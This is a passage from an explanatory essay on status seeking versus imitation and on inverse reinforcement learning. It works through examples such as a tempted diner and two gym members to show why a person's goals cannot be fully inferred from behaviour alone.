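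Unlike a rank term added by hand, this one predicts when the motive will be strong. Leaving one more unit moves a son past 1 per cent of his rivals if bequests are spread evenly between 100 and 200, but past 5 per cent if they are spread evenly between 140 and 160. Competition should therefore be fiercer where wealth is more equal, although Postlewaite notes that a somewhat different model gives the opposite result. If people buy expensive cars to reveal their wealth, they should also spend more on them in cities than in small towns, where the neighbours already know who is rich. This reason for saving disappears in a society where sons inherit their rank whatever their wealth.

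In another of these models, people invest as others do, even without private information to learn from, if they lose more by falling behind than they gain by getting ahead. The Brazilian investors whose friend won the lottery risked falling behind him, and their demand was higher than that of investors whose friend lost, who had a chance to get ahead. If rank was the motive, the investors minded falling behind more than they enjoyed getting ahead.

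Postlewaite concedes that people sometimes want rank even when it gets them nothing else. Someone playing a video game may be elated at beating the record even if nobody else will ever know. He also describes an experiment by Nadège Bault and colleagues in which people who did badly in a lottery felt worse if another player had done well than if they had played alone. The result with the Armani gift cards, if it holds up, also suggests that people sometimes want status for its own sake. Writing about a proud moment doesn't change what the clothes can get the wearer, so it should not have reduced demand among people who wanted them only for that.

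People therefore probably care about rank directly to some extent. A theorist can allow for this without making the theory fit any behaviour, provided that the utility function has one term for rank and there is independent evidence of what confers it. The Indonesian study had some such evidence. Researchers showed 500 people outside shopping centres pictures of the gold and platinum cards, and 59 per cent knew that the platinum card required a higher income. Among those who had a credit card or had seen a platinum one before, 71 per cent knew. The study did not test whether the customers who paid for the card's status would also pay for status elsewhere, as they should if their utility function is stable.

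### Seeking status and imitating those who have it

A status seeker chooses whatever raises their rank, while an imitator takes on the habits and tastes of high-ranking people without aiming at rank. Both may buy the watch that a famous actor wears. The seeker should lose interest if nobody will see it or if everyone else gets one, but the imitator should want it for as long as the actor wears it.

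Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also writes about the neuroscience of social behaviour, gives an account of status in *Social status part 2/2* that helps to explain why people might imitate high-status others. In his example, two people want different things, such as pizza and sushi, and the one whose wishes count for more is leading while the other is following. He defines status as a tacit shared understanding of how much someone can lead without meeting resistance.

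People follow others for various reasons. A tourist follows her guide because the guide knows the country, and an employee may follow a boss she hates because the boss could fire her. Byrnes's example of prestige is a teenage fan who meets a pop singer. If the singer wants to go to a certain bar, the fan wants to go there too, because admiration has changed her own preferences. The fan will never see the singer again and isn't trying to win her favour or gain status by imitating her.

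Byrnes doubts that people have an innate drive to imitate the successful. He suggests that people imitate those they like because the liking spreads to whatever they associate with them, and that people seek status because of a separate innate drive to feel liked or admired. This is speculation about the brain, unsupported by measurements, and as one reader commented, it doesn't explain why people pay so much for status symbols.

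The credit card experiments support status seeking. Nobody yet had a diamond card, so there was no high-ranking owner to imitate, and demand rose in response to news about people with lower incomes, which an imitator of the rich has no reason to care about. Simple imitation also doesn't explain why people would favour the platinum card in restaurants but not online. Even if customers had learned from richer people to want the most exclusive card and to show it off, as a defender of the copying description could argue, they would have copied the goal of having high rank and would be pursuing it like any other goal.

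The Brazilian experiment is evidence that people learn from a friend's choice and, less clearly, that they try to keep up with him. People who merely copied the friend's decision would have wanted the asset equally often whether or not the friend got it, since he had decided to buy it in both cases. The friends were ordinary clients, and Bursztyn and colleagues did not compare friends of high and low status. The Indonesian experiments also did not vary whom customers could copy. They are evidence that some people seek status, but not that imitating high-status people is rare. Status seekers may themselves be a minority, as almost four in five customers turned down the platinum card.

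One person can also imitate someone and seek their approval at the same time. In a reply to a reader of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes imagines Carol, who deeply admires Doris and takes up something Doris likes, such as honesty or baggy jeans. Carol enjoys doing so because she expects Doris to associate her with it and approve. An onlooker who saw only the jeans could not tell whether imitation or the desire for approval mattered more.

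## Inferring a person's goals from behaviour: the diner who walks past a donut shop

Much like the onlooker who sees only Carol's jeans, a computer that recommends restaurants or plans journeys has to infer what people want from what they do. The usual method assumes that people maximise utility, so it can go wrong when they don't.

### From choices to goals

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a computer learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's recorded actions to the reward function that best explains them, on the assumption that the person roughly maximises some reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists developed very similar mathematics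 in the 1980s to estimate preferences.

Since nobody chooses perfectly, most versions allow for random mistakes:

probability of an action ∝ e^(α × its expected utility)

If α is 0, the person chooses at random, and the higher α is, the fewer mistakes she makes. Suppose α is 1 and a diner picks a vegetarian café over a donut shop on 73 per cent of days. The café must then be worth 1 unit more to her, because e/(e + 1) is about 0.73.

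The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off things like traffic, distance and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Data alone never determine the reward. Rawat and Rust point out that we can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward is a noisy version of the twitching robot's utility function. Researchers therefore add restrictions, such as assuming that the reward depends on only a few features of a route. If a restriction is wrong, the model may still fit the recorded behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people do when conditions change.

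### A diner who gives in

A more serious problem is that people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a diner who takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, comes to a donut shop just before she gets there, and goes in. Another branch of the same donut chain was closer to where she started, so her walk was inefficient whether she wanted donuts or the café.

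Her behaviour makes sense if she discounts hyperbolically and is naive, meaning that she doesn't foresee her own change of mind. Suppose a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value to her, and that the full value is 10 for donuts and 24 for the café. The nearer donut branch is three steps from her starting point. The café is six steps away, and the route to it passes the other branch after four steps.

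| | Donuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 = 2.5 | 24/7 ≈ 3.4 |
| At the door of the second branch | 10 | 24/3 = 8 |

She sets off for the café but ends up with donuts. If we knew how she discounts but not what she likes, we could infer from this walk that the café is worth between 17.5 and 30 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearest donut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second branch.

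A sophisticated diner, who foresees the temptation, might take a longer route that avoids the shop. If the detour takes eight steps, the café is worth 24/9 ≈ 2.7 to her at the start, still more than the 2.5 for the nearest donuts. The detour only makes sense if she likes the café a lot but doesn't trust herself near the shop, so we can learn about both her tastes and her self-control from it.

Evans and colleagues also considered a diner who ate donuts on two occasions and took the detour to the café on a third. A model that assumed she was consistent implied that she preferred donuts and that the café visit was a random mistake. Their own model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café.

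A simplified calculation shows how the two models can lead to different conclusions. Suppose consistent diners follow their preference 80 per cent of the time. The probability of this record is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for a donut lover and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for a café lover, so donuts are four times as likely to be her favourite. Now add a sophisticated diner who prefers the café but could not avoid passing the shop on the two donut days. If she also does what we expect 80 per cent of the time, the probability of the record is 0.8³ = 0.512, four times that for the donut lover. But the conclusion depends heavily on what we assume about people before we watch them. If we thought such diners were only a quarter as common as donut lovers, the two explanations would be equally likely.

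### How people explain the same walks

Evans and colleagues compared their model with people's judgements because people have a lot of practice at working out what others want. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two trips that suggested the diner preferred the café, then one of the two walks. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the direct walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour.

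Without the earlier trips, temptation was a less popular explanation. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations and more often suggested that the diner had an ordinary preference or a false belief. She might not have known about the nearer donut shop, for example, or might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The model also scored these three explanations highest.

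In the last experiment, 50 people saw a record of two donut meals and one café meal, and 54 per cent thought the diner preferred the café. This is close to the model's 0.59, but it is also consistent with random guessing. The result suggests that many of them did more than count meals, but not that they could tell what she wanted.

People's judgements may also be a poor standard. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, found that people interpreting others' behaviour tend to assume it was chosen rationally. If so, a model that matched human judges would share that error.

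### Goals and mistakes

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which mistakes the diner could make. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a computer cannot learn both her goals and her mistakes just by watching her, however long it watches. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns that reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

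All of these combinations fit the diner's behaviour equally well:

| What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| The café more than donuts | Plans sensibly but gives in to nearby temptation |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | Acts the same way whatever she wants |
| To avoid doing what she does | Always picks the worst option |
| The exact opposite of the first row | Plans as in the first row, but for the opposite of what she wants |

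Only the first row looks reasonable, but a preference for simple explanations would not reliably select it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The theory that she gives in to temptation may well be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. But a program that generates her behaviour needs only another line or two to label everything she does as what she wants, so the second row is never much more complex than the first. The last row only reverses two signs, so it is also about as simple as the first.

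Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how large each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of these people's preferences would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake.

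Asking the diner what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. If she always did the opposite of what she wanted, she would also lie about her goals. We can learn from her answer only if we assume that people usually try to tell the truth about their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a mistake and cannot come from observation alone. People agree fairly often about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

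This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because we can plausibly assume that people are better than chance at getting what they want, which would rule out a diner who hates everything she chooses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests the more specific assumption that people's mistakes result from sensible use of limited time and computing power. That fits someone who takes a wrong turning because planning is hard, but it fits the diner less well, since noticing that the café is two steps further on takes hardly any thought. The paper also proposes giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation, but that already favours her earlier plan over her choice at the door.

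### Two gym members who behave alike

Even if we know exactly how someone plans and discounts future rewards, her goals can remain ambiguous. Skalse and Abate (2025) give an example with a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising in the next period −16, and enjoying the benefits in the period after that 30. The person discounts by 1/(1 + t), where t is the number of periods until the reward. At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. If she is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee this change, she buys the membership and then goes home without exercising.

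We can add a second member, with the same discounting, who likes owning a membership, slightly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it.

| | Reward for buying | Reward for exercising | Later benefit | Value of buying, at the start | Value of exercising, once a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 |
| Second member | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last two columns determine what a naive member does, including how often she slips, so we could never tell these two apart by watching them. Yet if we ignore discounting, the first would be better off exercising and the second would not. A computer that confused them would either nag someone who is happy as she is or stop helping someone who wants help.

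Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any setting where every sequence of choices eventually ends. In such a setting, each reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different best plan under exponential discounting. The exception is when both kinds of discounting reduce the weight by the same proportion between now and the next period.

New options can distinguish some people whose behaviour otherwise looks the same. If the gym offered a free but binding promise to exercise, the first member would accept it at the start and the second would refuse. But Skalse and Abate's result would also apply to the enlarged set of options, so other pairs of members would still look alike. Rawat and Rust describe a more encouraging result for people who discount exponentially and choose with random noise. If we observe such a person in two environments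 where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences, we can recover her rewards, apart from a constant. But we must know how she plans, so this doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

### Limited foresight and unfinished learning

Recent research has tried to make the assumed planner more realistic. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. The standard method assumes people add up rewards over the whole future. The new method assumes they look ahead a limited number of steps, which varies with the situation, and rely on a rough estimate for anything beyond that. The table shows how often people took the action each method rated most likely, in episodes not used for training.

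| | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Goals, with limited and varying foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without goals | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limited foresight helped considerably, but a program that learned which action people take in each situation, without any goals, did better still. This doesn't show that the participants had no goals, because Kim and colleagues had trained that program directly to predict actions. The inferred goals also reflected more than what people did most often. In all ten combinations of road position and distance from a car, the inferred reward for pedestrians was higher for moving forward than for standing still, even though people more often stood still in six of them. This makes sense if they wanted to get across and were waiting for a gap.

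Inferred goals should be most useful when conditions change, but only if they are right. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car may fail in the countryside if the rewards it learned from city driving reflect how city traffic behaves as well as what drivers want. But they also cite two studies in which economists estimated people's preferences from the control group of a field experiment and correctly predicted how the treatment group would respond. Kim and colleagues tested their methods on new maps and traffic scenarios, but kept the tasks the same.

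Other people choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can learn from such a person, for example a diner who has just moved to town. Suppose she learns well enough that her average loss per meal, compared with always eating at her favourite place, shrinks towards zero. An observer who always guesses that she likes her most recent choice best will then do almost as well as she does. But the observer may never learn how much she likes anything else. If she settles on the café, the observer may not be able to tell whether she likes donuts nearly as much or not at all.

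We could learn more from her mistakes if they followed the formula with α. If she kept going to the donut shop on 27 per cent of days, we could again infer a difference of 1 unit, provided we knew α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the strength of preferences in this case, as long as the person's estimates become accurate over time and the observer knows the total of the rewards. Both results assume that she has fixed tastes to discover.

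Some people may not rank their options exactly. A diner who picks the café half the time may value the two places equally or, like Wentworth's pizza agent, be unable to compare them. The formula assigns the places equal value in both cases, so it predicts that a free coffee at the café would sway her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends giving each option several scores, or a range, so that a computer can represent options that a person can't compare.

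### Whose goals count in a divided person

Evans and colleagues count the café as the diner's real preference because it has the higher utility before discounting. That matches her plan at the start but not her choice at the door, where donuts are worth 10 to her and the café 8. The data don't determine whether a computer should help her follow the plan or the choice.

The diner could also be modelled as a group of exponential discounters, with discount factors δ spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose discount functions average to the same hyperbolic curve. All the members would value the café at 24 and donuts at 10, and would differ only in how much they discount delayed rewards. An observer who inferred those values would be right about every member but still not know whether to steer the diner past the shop.

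At the start, only about a quarter of the committee's members prefer the café to the nearest donuts, since that requires 24δ⁶ to be greater than 10δ³. The committee sets off for the café anyway, because the impatient members hardly care about either meal when both are several steps away. At the door, about 35 per cent would walk on. If each member had one vote, donuts would win both times, so the plan that looks like her considered preference is what only a patient minority wants.

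Sub-agents with different tastes, such as one that wants donuts and another that wants to be healthy, are even harder to identify because they have no shared values to find. One approach is to let the reward change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this can make the reward ambiguous at every step, and proposes choosing the explanation with the fewest changes. The diner's walk needs only one change, at the door, from wanting the café to wanting donuts. But hyperbolic discounting can explain the walk without any change, so the number of goals we infer depends on which kinds of planner we consider.

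Krügel and Uhl would say that neither self is the true one. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, similarly argue that a person who disagrees with her past self need not be irrational, just as two people who want different things need not be. If so, a computer that always enforced the earlier plan would be favouring one self over another.

A commitment device doesn't avoid the question of whether the planner or the doer should win, even though the person decides for herself whether to use it, because whichever gets the offer first has an advantage. If an app offers at breakfast to block donut purchases, the planner can bind the doer, and the doer never gets a similar chance to bind the planner. Detours and payments for commitment show that the planner exists and how strong its preferences are, but not that it should win. I think designers should usually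 give the planner some extra weight when a person keeps making the same plan after years of experience, but they should present this as a judgement about what is good for her.

### Whose goals an imitator reveals

If a person is copying someone, inverse reinforcement learning may infer a goal that she doesn't have. An algorithm that treated the zoo visitors as maximisers and correctly modelled the transparent box would infer that they enjoyed striking its false ceiling. The Honduran farmers who plant maize with sorghum would appear to have a precise aversion to drought, even if they were following custom and had never weighed the risk. The inferred aversion might predict what they plant in ordinary years, but it would probably give the wrong prediction if someone offered them a better crop that none of their neighbours grew.

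The diner might be going to the café only because a friend she admires eats there. An algorithm would infer that she values the café highly, and its predictions would fail as soon as the friend switched to the noodle shop and she followed. We could repair the model by giving her the goal of eating wherever her friend eats. That goal would be stable and her own, although her friend would decide where she ate. If she had instead adopted her friend's vegetarianism and kept to it after the friend left town, she would have made the friend's goal her own.

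To tell these cases apart, an observer needs to see what happens when the friend changes restaurants or leaves town, or when roadworks block the usual route. Someone who wants to reach the café will look for another way, whereas someone who has only copied the walk may not know what to do. Years of ordinary lunches may include none of these events, so a computer could process records of them all without determining whether the goal it inferred was the diner's or her friend's.
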